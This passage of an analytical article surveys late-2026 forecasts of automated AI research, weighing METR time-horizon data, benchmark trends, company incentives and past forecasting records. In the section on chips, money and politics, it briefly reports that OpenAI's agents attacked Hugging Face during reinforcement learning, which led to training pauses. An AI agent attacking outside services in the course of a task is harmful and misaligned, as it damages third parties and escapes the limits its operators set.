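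Clark, for example, changed his date because he decided that an idea was no longer missing. He had worried that AI might become excellent at coding without learning which experiments are worth running. A benchmark called TasteVal then showed progress in this kind of judgement. Performance had recently doubled about every three months when measured by the experimental compute that models needed, but it doubled every 14.6 months when measured by the quality of the final result on a fixed budget. An eightfold improvement takes nine months at the first rate and more than three and a half years at the second, so the same benchmark could support a forecast of either 2027 or the end of the decade.

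### Chips, money and politics

Part of recent progress may come from spending that cannot keep growing so fast. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of training compute. When reinforcement learning takes only 1% of a training budget, a company can spend ten times as much on it and raise the total by just 9%. When it takes half, the same increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. The post still says the recent pace suggests a median of about three years until AGI.

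Financial trends also have limits that a chart doesn't show. According to Twyman, the podcaster Rob Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its early 2026 rate, it would equal the output of the world economy in early 2028. Growth will obviously slow before then, but the calculation doesn't show when. Forecasters who extrapolate AI capabilities have the same problem, and they don't know the upper limit either.

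Political decisions are even harder to extrapolate. In August 2026, OpenAI announced it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold until 28 August. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after another incident, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra still came out in November. Pauses of this length move a forecast date by weeks or months.

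A coordinated slowdown could have a much larger effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. AI Futures' forecast of 2027 assumes no such slowdown, so nobody will be able to check it if one happens. In the same post, AI Futures urges companies and governments to bring one about.

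Forecasts of when AI will change society also depend on how quickly institutions adopt it. HotNews.ro reports that Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that enormous real-world inertia will delay complete social change. This is a strong reason to expect hospitals and courts to change slowly, but a much weaker reason to expect AI research to do so, since a laboratory can adopt its own models as soon as they work.

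### Evidence inside the companies

The companies that hold the best data on AI research have a financial interest in how people interpret it. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. It adds that groups like METR still have access only at the companies' discretion.

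Companies may have reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Investors may like to hear that progress has doubled in speed, but the same news may worry regulators. The earlier risk report understated Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that the bias isn't always towards hype.

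Data from staff can be weak evidence even when it is honest. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February case about the risk from automated research and found that the case did not adequately support its conclusions. The case relied partly on a survey of how employees used Anthropic's models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

This matters for the November forecasts because AI Futures used several methods that seem to agree:

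| Method | Date for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Growth model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extension of self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

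Five methods give dates within about 18 months of one another. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because most of the methods use METR's estimate for Anthropic, Anthropic's own ratings or workers' reports about themselves. If Anthropic's recent acceleration turns out to be unusual or temporary, several of the dates will move together.

Naam uses little Anthropic data because OpenAI has published far more detail and Google has started to do the same. The most prominent short and long forecasts of November 2026 therefore rest mainly on evidence from different laboratories. Some of the disagreement might disappear if Anthropic released success rates by task length, or if METR spent eleven weeks at OpenAI.

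Outsiders also differ in how much they had already inferred from what the companies were saying. METR's findings did not surprise Mowshowitz, and he changed his forecast only slightly. He puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others are now treating a real possibility as the expected outcome.

### The record of past forecasts

Many recent forecasts have been too slow. FRI's panel underestimated progress on a coding benchmark, and FRI says recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Early in 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* predicted a METR horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and Mythos Preview had passed 15 hours by spring. A Redwood author had expected horizons on easily checked tasks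 to be about 4 times METR's, rather than 20 times.

The largest forecasting error was underestimating how much AI would speed up AI progress. METR's figures imply that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of those AI Futures had published less than three months earlier, had put the chance of this much acceleration by November at less than 4%. Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast.

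However, these misses are only as certain as METR's estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were 1.3 times. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, it would then contribute a factor of 1.24, which is inside Greenblatt's range.

Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures graded its 2025 scenario during 2026 and found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, objected that this figure was too generous because it mostly reflected benchmarks and data-centre construction. The speed-up of research, which matters most to the scenario, was at 17% of its predicted level. In reply, the scenario's side pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. After METR's study, AI Futures calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Within a year,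 the forecast went from looking clearly wrong to looking slightly too cautious, mainly because a better measurement became available.

Kokotajlo's own forecasts moved in both directions. At the end of 2025, he wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and put his estimate at around 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 his median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. In August, he gave automated AI research a 50% chance before 2029, and in November he expected it in 2027. Because the milestones changed, these dates are not all directly comparable.

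Changing a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but a median that moves by years and then returns within twelve months is only weakly constrained by evidence. AI Futures also changed its method, from relying on METR's time horizons in its original model to using measures of uplift and revenue in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Kokotajlo's earlier record is better. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got nearly all of it right up to early 2025. It lists three errors. American restrictions on chip exports to China and AI's success at the board game Diplomacy both came sooner than he had predicted, and a wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge, but the errors he lists are specific enough to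 check.

This record supports wide error bars. It also gives some reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI's abilities will soon stop improving, because short-range predictions of benchmark results have more often been too low. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of it against the outcome, and skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to an event with no precedent. Neither outcome would prove a forecast of 35–65% before 2028 wrong. Judging whether a forecaster's percentages are reliable would take many such forecasts, and people tend to remember the most striking successes and failures.

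Some predictions are too vague to score. Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research had to work out a testable version of this prediction before arguing that it was unlikely to come true. Redwood credits Anthropic for making a prediction but wishes it had included intermediate ones, which would have let people notice an error before the deadline.

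### The best arguments on each side

People who expect automated AI research by 2027 or 2028 argue that very little has to go right. AI research is mostly done on computers, much of it produces a measurable result, and laboratories can use their best models before anyone else. The models need only the skills that AI research requires. Their time horizons have grown for years, despite changes of method and repeated predictions of a slowdown, and the newest data suggests faster growth than before. Even if horizons were a hundred times shorter on real work than on tests, closing the gap would take fewer than seven doublings, or less than two years at METR's faster rate.

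Sceptics reply that the calculation extrapolates the wrong trend. On Naam's reading, the 80% horizon inside OpenAI is not doubling every three months, so a gap of that size could take far longer to close. They also question whether the acceleration at Anthropic has much to do with AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, which is only one of those inputs.

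The strongest argument for long timelines is about reliability. If an agent succeeds at 80% of 16-minute tasks, and a four-hour project consists of 15 such tasks that must each succeed independently, the agent will finish the project only 3.5% of the time. It would almost never succeed at work that lasts months. On this view, impressive results on long tests come from unusual problems where the agent can use a program to detect its mistakes.

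Forecasters with short timelines can accept the arithmetic but dispute the assumption that an agent can't correct its mistakes. If the agent can check each step and try up to three times, its chance of getting a step right rises from 80% to 99.2%, and its chance of finishing all 15 steps to 89%. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours, far more than they would if each step failed independently, so they evidently recover from some of their mistakes.

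Retrying helps only when the agent can recognise a failure. It works for a crashed training run but much less well for a poor choice of experiment, and the most damaging errors in the shadow evaluations were of this second kind. Forecasters with short timelines expect judgement to improve as coding did, and TasteVal provides some support for this. Its measure with the slower growth supports their opponents, because it shows the quality of research results at a fixed budget taking more than a year to double. The evidence favours the short forecasts for the narrow target of automating well-specified research. For AI that chooses its own research directions well, or that outperforms experts at everything, a date of 2027 depends on abilities that have so far improved more slowly or that nobody has measured well.
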